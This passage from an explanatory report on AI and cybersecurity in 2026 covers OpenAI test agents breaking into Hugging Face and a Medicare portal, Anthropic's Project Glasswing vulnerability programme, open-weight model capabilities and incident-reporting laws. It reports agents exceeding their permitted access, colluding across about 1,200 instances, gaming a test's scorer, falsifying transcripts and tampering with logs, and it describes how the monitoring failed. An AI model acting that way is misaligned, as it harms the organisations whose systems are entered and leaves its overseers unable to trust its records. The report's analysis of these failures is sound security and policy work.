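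Both approaches make assistants less useful. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that such restrictions can make it ignore relevant information. Akhond and colleagues gathered advice from Reddit users that was mostly about containment: giving the agent few permissions, isolating it, restricting its network access, protecting its passwords, reviewing its add-ons, monitoring it, and having a person approve risky actions. The software firm could follow this advice by letting its support agent copy data only to each clinic's own backup server, which would have stopped the theft of the patient database. Requiring approval is more inconvenient, because people install agents like OpenClaw to get things done while they sleep.

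## When a company's own agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026

Some security incidents involve no attacker. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing or training entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies ran these agents and kept records of what they did, so they could notice these incidents much more easily than misuse or prompt injection. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to recognise one break-in as its own and almost two months to find another.

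### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the systems behind Hugging Face's website, where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, largely with its own AI tools. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it didn't know who was responsible.

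OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the two companies linked the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to seemingly unrelated odd activity in its own research systems. On 20 July, staff following up that alert found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys because the intruder had taken them, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

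According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know whose agents were involved. OpenAI had records of the agents but hadn't connected them with the news. As in the clinic example, several organisations had the same traces in their files. In this case, the organisations compared them in less than a day.

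The explanation came nine days after the attack, but OpenAI had had warnings since May. Late that month, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

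OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More alerts would probably not have helped much, because the monitoring tools worked on both 27 June and 5 July, but nobody with the authority to end the tests connected the signals.

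### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, the same day as a review by METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents behaved. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They did the work unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

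The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, but the reviewers think they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. If the reviewers are right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

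Their review covered a narrow period. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the signs in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but most public information about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had brought it in as an adviser.

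According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough outside investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of training data for similar behaviour, and the ability to run the models involved. Interviews would be especially useful for the 27 June alert, because the agents' transcripts can't show why a person decided to let them continue.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an unreleased agent research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then, on 18 June, entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found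 no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using a public inbox for reports of security flaws. That was 84 days after the access, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time, because the access happened early on 19 June in Canberra.

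The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. The government was responsible for about 14 days of the 98-day delay between the access and the announcement.

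OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia, 84 days in total. Faster detection would have shortened the first delay, and a legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the second. If a law had required notice within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard 27 days sooner, but still 57 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that a government review has recommended considering such a deadline.

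OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. The meeting was an obvious opportunity to tell the government about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by then, though this doesn't show that Altman knew about it.

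The government had not detected the breach itself. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). When Albanese announced the breach, he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 10 November, the government published and accepted the review's 18 recommendations, but it did not publish the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the portal kept logs that would have revealed the agent or, if it did, whether anyone checked them.

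OpenAI's notice is much easier to check. In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which show when OpenAI's email arrived and who read it. The date OpenAI discovered the breach is still known only from the company's own account.

### Searching old records

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching back through what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that keeps transcripts of its agents' work can search them again once it knows what behaviour to look for. Before July, few people would have thought to check whether an agent researching health statistics had broken into a government server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. Information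 Age reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of the hearing, although a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in.

Anthropic also searched its past evaluation runs, and on 30 July it disclosed that its models had affected three outside organisations. In September, Google confirmed its own events from May. The date of a public statement doesn't show when a company found out or when it told the organisations affected, so Google's four months can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 84 days.

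The table compares OpenAI's incidents. The third is a breach of a New South Wales government system about a week before the hearing.

| Event | Who noticed first | Days until OpenAI knew | Days until OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 | 9 |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | 54 | 84 |
| New South Wales | OpenAI | 2 at most | 2 at most |

Kwon said new monitoring made the faster warning to New South Wales possible. It checks models during training and raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. The faster warning is a large improvement if it lasts, but one quick warning, given while the company was under investigation in the same country, is weak evidence that it will. The Medicare agent's task also involved internet research, so the monitoring has to distinguish permitted website visits from break-ins.

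At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. How reassuring this is depends on the search's chance of catching a real breach. If there had been three breaches and the search had an 80% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all three would be 0.2³, or less than 1%. If it had only a 30% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all three would be 0.7³, or about 34%. Anthropic could roughly estimate this chance by checking whether the same search, without any hints, finds the three organisations the company already knows about.

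The records may also be wrong. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined were falsified, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the scorer. Nichols and colleagues warned of this problem. Hugging Face had its own records to compare with OpenAI's, but the Medicare search could not be checked this way because Services Australia had noticed nothing.

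### What the incidents imply about customers' agents

OpenAI's incidents arose in testing and training, and the company argues that its customers' agents are much safer. It says a research model used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that the models ran with reduced safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also has an automatic review system that checks agents' actions in its products. It ran this system on some of the July transcripts and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

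These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but the safeguards plausibly help a great deal. Whether they help enough depends on how widely agents are used. If one test run in 1,000 led to an attempted break-in, a 100-fold reduction would lower that to one in 100,000. Ten million customer tasks at that rate would still produce 100 attempts. The real number could be far lower, because few customers ask an agent to hack anything.

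OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents, but the Medicare case shows that a break-in can start from an ordinary request. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, which a journalist or a health economist might also ask an agent to do. They might ask for figures without knowing that the government doesn't publish them, and so give the agent an impossible task. The agent that entered the portal lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so the case doesn't show that a customer's agent would do the same.

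A break-in by a customer's agent could also be harder to discover. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer would have no transcripts to search, and the health economist would probably see only a table of figures.

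## Project Glasswing: repairing software before attack capabilities spread

OpenAI and Anthropic searched old transcripts in 2026, but this method finds a break-in only after it has happened. Repairing a software flaw before anyone exploits it prevents the break-in, whoever the attacker is and even if they use a model that no company monitors. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its main attempt to do this, a month before the Anthropic Institute raised the question of faster repairs in its agenda.

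### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. In its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

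Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to stop customers from using the model for attacks, so it gave the model only to selected defenders. The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

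The plan depends on defenders having a head start, because attackers who later get a similar model can't use flaws that have already been repaired. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

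### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is a free library of cryptographic code that billions of devices use. When one of these devices connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed digital document that proves whose server it is. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, and wrote a working exploit. With it, an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. Anthropic described the flaw on 22 May in a progress report that shares its title with the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

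One of six outside security firms, or sometimes Anthropic itself, then usually reproduces the flaw, rates its severity, checks that no fix exists, and reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), maintainers generally have 90 days before the company publishes the flaw, and may get another 14 if they are making progress. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is seven days.

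wolfSSL's maintainers had released a patch by 22 May, and the flaw now has a public record, CVE-2026-5194, with a critical rating. After a patch comes out, Anthropic usually waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Installation can take far longer than that. Suppose one of the clinics from the earlier example has a heart monitor that uses wolfSSL to send readings to a server. The manufacturer has to build the new version into the monitor's software, test it and release an update. A technician at the clinic then has to install the update when no patient is using the machine. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the flaw will remain until the clinic throws the monitor away.

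### Claims, confirmations and patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) recorded what the dashboard showed in May, so readers can compare the two dates.

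| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Claude |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | Mostly outside firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Outside firms for some, Claude alone for others |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Maintainers |

The candidates are all the flaws Claude suspected, before anyone checked them. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94% of those to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The 629 patches are the best evidence that Claude's findings were useful, because the maintainers thought those flaws were worth changing their code to fix. The dashboard doesn't show how many users have installed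 the patches.

Claude identifies flaws much more reliably than it rates their severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094 (62% of the total). A count of serious flaws based only on Claude's ratings is therefore probably much too high.

Anthropic's most widely repeated figure is harder to check. In May, it said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. It named only a few of the contributors, such as the internet company Cloudflare, which found 400 of the flaws, and it didn't say who had rated the rest. Publishing details before the partners had repaired their products would have helped attackers, but without those details, outsiders can't verify the total.

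When Anthropic can't yet describe an open-source flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. Changing a single word would change the hash, so a match proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding later, though it doesn't prove that the flaw was real.

### How a backlog grows

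Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 in those 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports are wrong. Still, several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

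A hypothetical example shows why this happens. A project's volunteers receive ten reports a month and can repair 12 flaws, so they keep up. A model then raises the number of reports to 60 a month, but the volunteers can repair only 20 flaws a month, even with AI.

backlog = (reports per month − repairs per month) × months

After six months the backlog is (60 − 20) × 6 = 240 reports. But it reaches 60 after only six weeks, and from then on a new report that waits its turn will pass the 90-day deadline before anyone has repaired the flaw.

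The volunteers could avoid the worst of this by repairing serious flaws first. If 12 of the 60 monthly reports are serious, they can fix all 12 and still have time for eight others. But if Claude overrates severity as often as it did in May, they will receive about 19 reports marked as serious, and dealing with those will take nearly all their time.

Eventually the model runs out of flaws to find. If the project started with 360, the reports would stop after six months and the volunteers would finish the repairs a year later. An attacker who got a similar model in month ten would find 160 flaws still open. The attacker might also find a flaw that defenders haven't reported yet. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, raises this possibility about Anthropic's backlog.

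Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source software gets fixed. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

### The Cyber Mission

On 8 October, Anthropic announced a package called the Cyber Mission, two days after it moved Project Glasswing's members to the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. The package includes OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects for free at their maintainers' request. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that projects had submitted 116 applications by the announcement.

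The scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers, without a person checking them first. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), this removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers. Professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version had marked high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better.

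Duplicates may be a bigger nuisance than the test suggests. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers about 5,000 unreviewed reports. The dashboard for 2 November lists only 3,225 because, the company says, it found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. Maintainers had still spent time reading those duplicates.

Anthropic says the scanner is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic also drops the 90-day deadline for findings that nobody has checked. Both rules are sensible, but they mean the scanner will be least helpful to the projects with the longest backlogs, which need people to write and test repairs.

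The other part of the Cyber Mission, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, covers power grids, water systems and other equipment that operators can't simply switch off for an update. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* says that known flaws in these systems can stay open for years, and that operators depend on a few suppliers to install patches. Under the programme, Anthropic gives such suppliers access to its best models and sends its engineers to help on site. The first participants include the industrial security company Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. The main bottleneck is installing patches, and the programme addresses it more directly than another scanner would, although engineers still have to wait until the equipment can be shut down.

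Anthropic doesn't claim that its efforts have made software safe. In May, it warned of new risks during the period when models find flaws quickly but people patch them slowly. In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

### How long the head start lasts

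Defenders keep their advantage only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examines two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

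On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the two open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

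The range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse in the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyberattacks when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. None of them includes defenders who fight back.

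AISI also cautioned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, in mid-August. It initially limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but later released the weights.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, a test using flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks sampled from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. The team also gave a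 smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from the conclusion that open models are dangerous. The article adds that running an unrestricted GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A state or a well-funded gang would still be able to run it, though many petty criminals would not.

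Other evidence supports part of Anthropic's finding. Z.ai itself claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of finding known flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios run by the testing company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Benchmarks built on well-known software may therefore overstate how well it would do against a program it has never seen.

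### Models that nobody monitors

A ban can't stop someone who runs a model on their own computer, as with the surveillance platform in Mali. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an attacker can also train such a model further for specific targets. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can alter them. Anthropic altered the weights of a copy of GLM-5.3, which then refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

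Open-weight models also make developers' records harder to interpret. If 300 of 1,000 attackers switched from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic would see misuse of Claude fall by 30% while the total number of attacks stayed the same. A study like the one of 832 banned accounts could then wrongly suggest that attacks had declined.

Withholding open models also hurts defenders. According to The Stack, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because government restrictions on cybersecurity AI kept it from using Anthropic's newest models. An open-weight model can also run privately, so a hospital investigating a break-in wouldn't have to send its records to an AI company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judges that the release made both sides of the debate over open weights more credible.

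Anthropic argues that some competitors have closed the gap partly by distilling Claude's answers. It attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, compared with about 3 million to Moonshot AI. The number alone doesn't prove distillation, because 10,000 programmers each sending Claude 100 requests a day for 150 days would produce 150 million exchanges through ordinary work. The content of the requests would be better evidence, for example if thousands of accounts asked for step-by-step reasoning on the same kinds of problem. An outside reviewer would need Anthropic's records of those requests and the accused companies' records of what they trained their models on.

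Even if the allegations are true, stopping distillation would not stop capabilities from spreading. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, including on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Any developer with a good base model and enough computers can try the same.

### Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

The best evidence for the attacker's advantage comes from flaws that already have a patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to exploit computers that still run the old one. This used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The patches took a median of 19 days to reach users after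 appearing in Firefox's public code.

The researchers also tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Neither result amounts to a full attack, because the Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine outside the browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has access to the computer. Attackers also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

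But faster exploits can turn a responsible patching schedule into a risky one:

days exposed = days until users install the patch − days until attackers have an exploit

Microsoft's automatic service for organisations takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis. On this schedule, every device is patched 19 days before an attacker who needs 30 days can exploit the flaw, but the slowest devices are exposed for nearly 11 days to an attacker who needs a few hours.

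Firefox is also the strongest case on the defenders' side. Mozilla, which makes the browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. No attacker can use those flaws against an updated browser, however good their model is. Defenders can also search their code before they release it, and rewrite it in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. An attacker needs only one way in and might still find a flaw that Mozilla missed, but it should be harder to find than the first.

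These findings are compatible, because the outcome depends on how quickly a repair reaches users. A browser that updates itself every week should eventually become safer with AI, especially if its maker has enough staff to keep up with the reports. A heart monitor may get only one update a year, and attackers can now use a published patch to work out an attack within hours, often long before the monitor is repaired. Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, but much of the equipment in clinics and water plants will be exposed before then.

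### Who received the model first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as limiting Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. *Cartel or Not?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, defends the word "cartel" for this arrangement and argues that a company with such a discovery should have coordinated the repairs quietly and published afterwards. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company withheld the technical details of those flaws, so the announcement gave attackers little they could use. But the partners could repair their products, and advertise having done so, months before smaller competitors could use the same model.

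Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software protects many others, and that repairing their code reduces the risk for billions of people. It has also widened access several times. On 18 May, it began letting partners share what they learned with others who might have similar flaws, which its earlier rules had not permitted (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The 150 new members joined in June. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with its newer Mythos 5 model and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

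The reply is convincing for software that nearly everyone uses. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic benefits even if it has never heard of Mythos Preview. The reply is less convincing for the firm that makes the clinics' support agent. No large partner has a reason to search that firm's code, and in April the firm could not use the best model to search it itself. Anthropic says many weaker public models already find large numbers of flaws, so the firm could have started with one of those, but an attacker could have used the same model.

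## Public institutes and reporting laws

Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview, and it also chooses which misuse to publish and which outsiders may study its records. A government that doesn't want to depend on these choices can employ its own researchers, as the United Kingdom has done, or make developers report what goes wrong. California, New York and the European Union have written rules requiring such reports.

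### The UK institute's view from outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and strengthened its focus on security. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, describes the institute's priority risks, which include AI-assisted cyberattacks, crime, dual-use science, the loss of human control over AI systems, and the manipulation of public opinion. Much of the work on these risks involves testing models. For example, the institute has built a benchmark that measures whether an AI system could copy itself without human help.

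According to the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the institute's Societal Resilience Team monitors how people deploy frontier models and gives the government risk assessments. The team focuses on serious harms that current or near-term models make possible and that it can realistically track. It has begun with overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as how to run an energy grid, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets.

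The team's work has four steps, applied here to an invented case in which hospital staff use chatbots to sort security alerts.

1. Map real use. The team finds out which sectors and groups use AI, and for what, including uses that employers never approved. It learns that night staff at some hospitals ask a chatbot which alerts they can ignore.
2. Measure vulnerability and impact. It identifies the hospitals where nobody else checks the alerts, and works out what would happen to their neighbours if one had to turn ambulances away.
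3. Build monitoring systems. It chooses an indicator, such as the share of hospitals that rely on chatbots in this way, and tracks it over time.
4. Test solutions. It tries out a remedy, such as having a person review a sample of the ignored alerts, before recommending it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that starts from the places where people use AI, rather than from conversations as Anthropic's researchers do. The team can therefore learn things that conversations would not reveal, such as whether a hospital could cope if its chatbot stopped working. But AISI says that reliable data on how and why people use advanced AI are lacking. Its methods include scraping data, modelling threats and observing people using AI in experiments. It also funds outside researchers through a grant programme called the Challenge Fund.

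These methods measure common habits better than they detect rare attacks. If the team surveyed 400 randomly chosen hospitals and 40 said their staff used chatbots to sort alerts, the true share would probably be within three percentage points of 10%, provided the hospitals answered honestly. They might be reluctant to admit to a practice they never approved. But if AI-assisted attackers broke into one hospital in 5,000 each year, a sample of 400 would contain 0.08 victims on average. Scraping public forums might turn up criminals discussing such attacks, but careful criminals would talk elsewhere.

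AISI has other advantages over a company. According to techUK, partnerships with frontier developers give it access to their models, and it tests both open-source and proprietary systems. It can therefore find out whether a dangerous skill is limited to one model or common to many. It also draws on information from the rest of government, which could include intelligence about hostile groups. Neither account mentions any general access to customers' conversations. If AISI found that three models could each plan a break-in at a hospital, it would still have to ask their developers whether any customers had tried to use them for that purpose.

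The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed GLM-5.2's hacking skills, also tests models and works on how to measure their security.

### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

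- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

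New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's four triggers almost word for word but allows much less time to report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to do so. Developers can voluntarily sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act.

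| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of four critical safety incidents | The same four | A model's direct or indirect role in serious harm, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
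| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Set under the AI Act, since the code is voluntary |

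In both states, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a large enough model would have to report an incident, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. A $1 million penalty is only 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

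The EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The California and New York laws both exempt incident reports from public records requests, so it will be hard to tell from official publications how well they work. California's emergency office must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027, and New York's office from January 2028.

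### One hospital break-in under three laws

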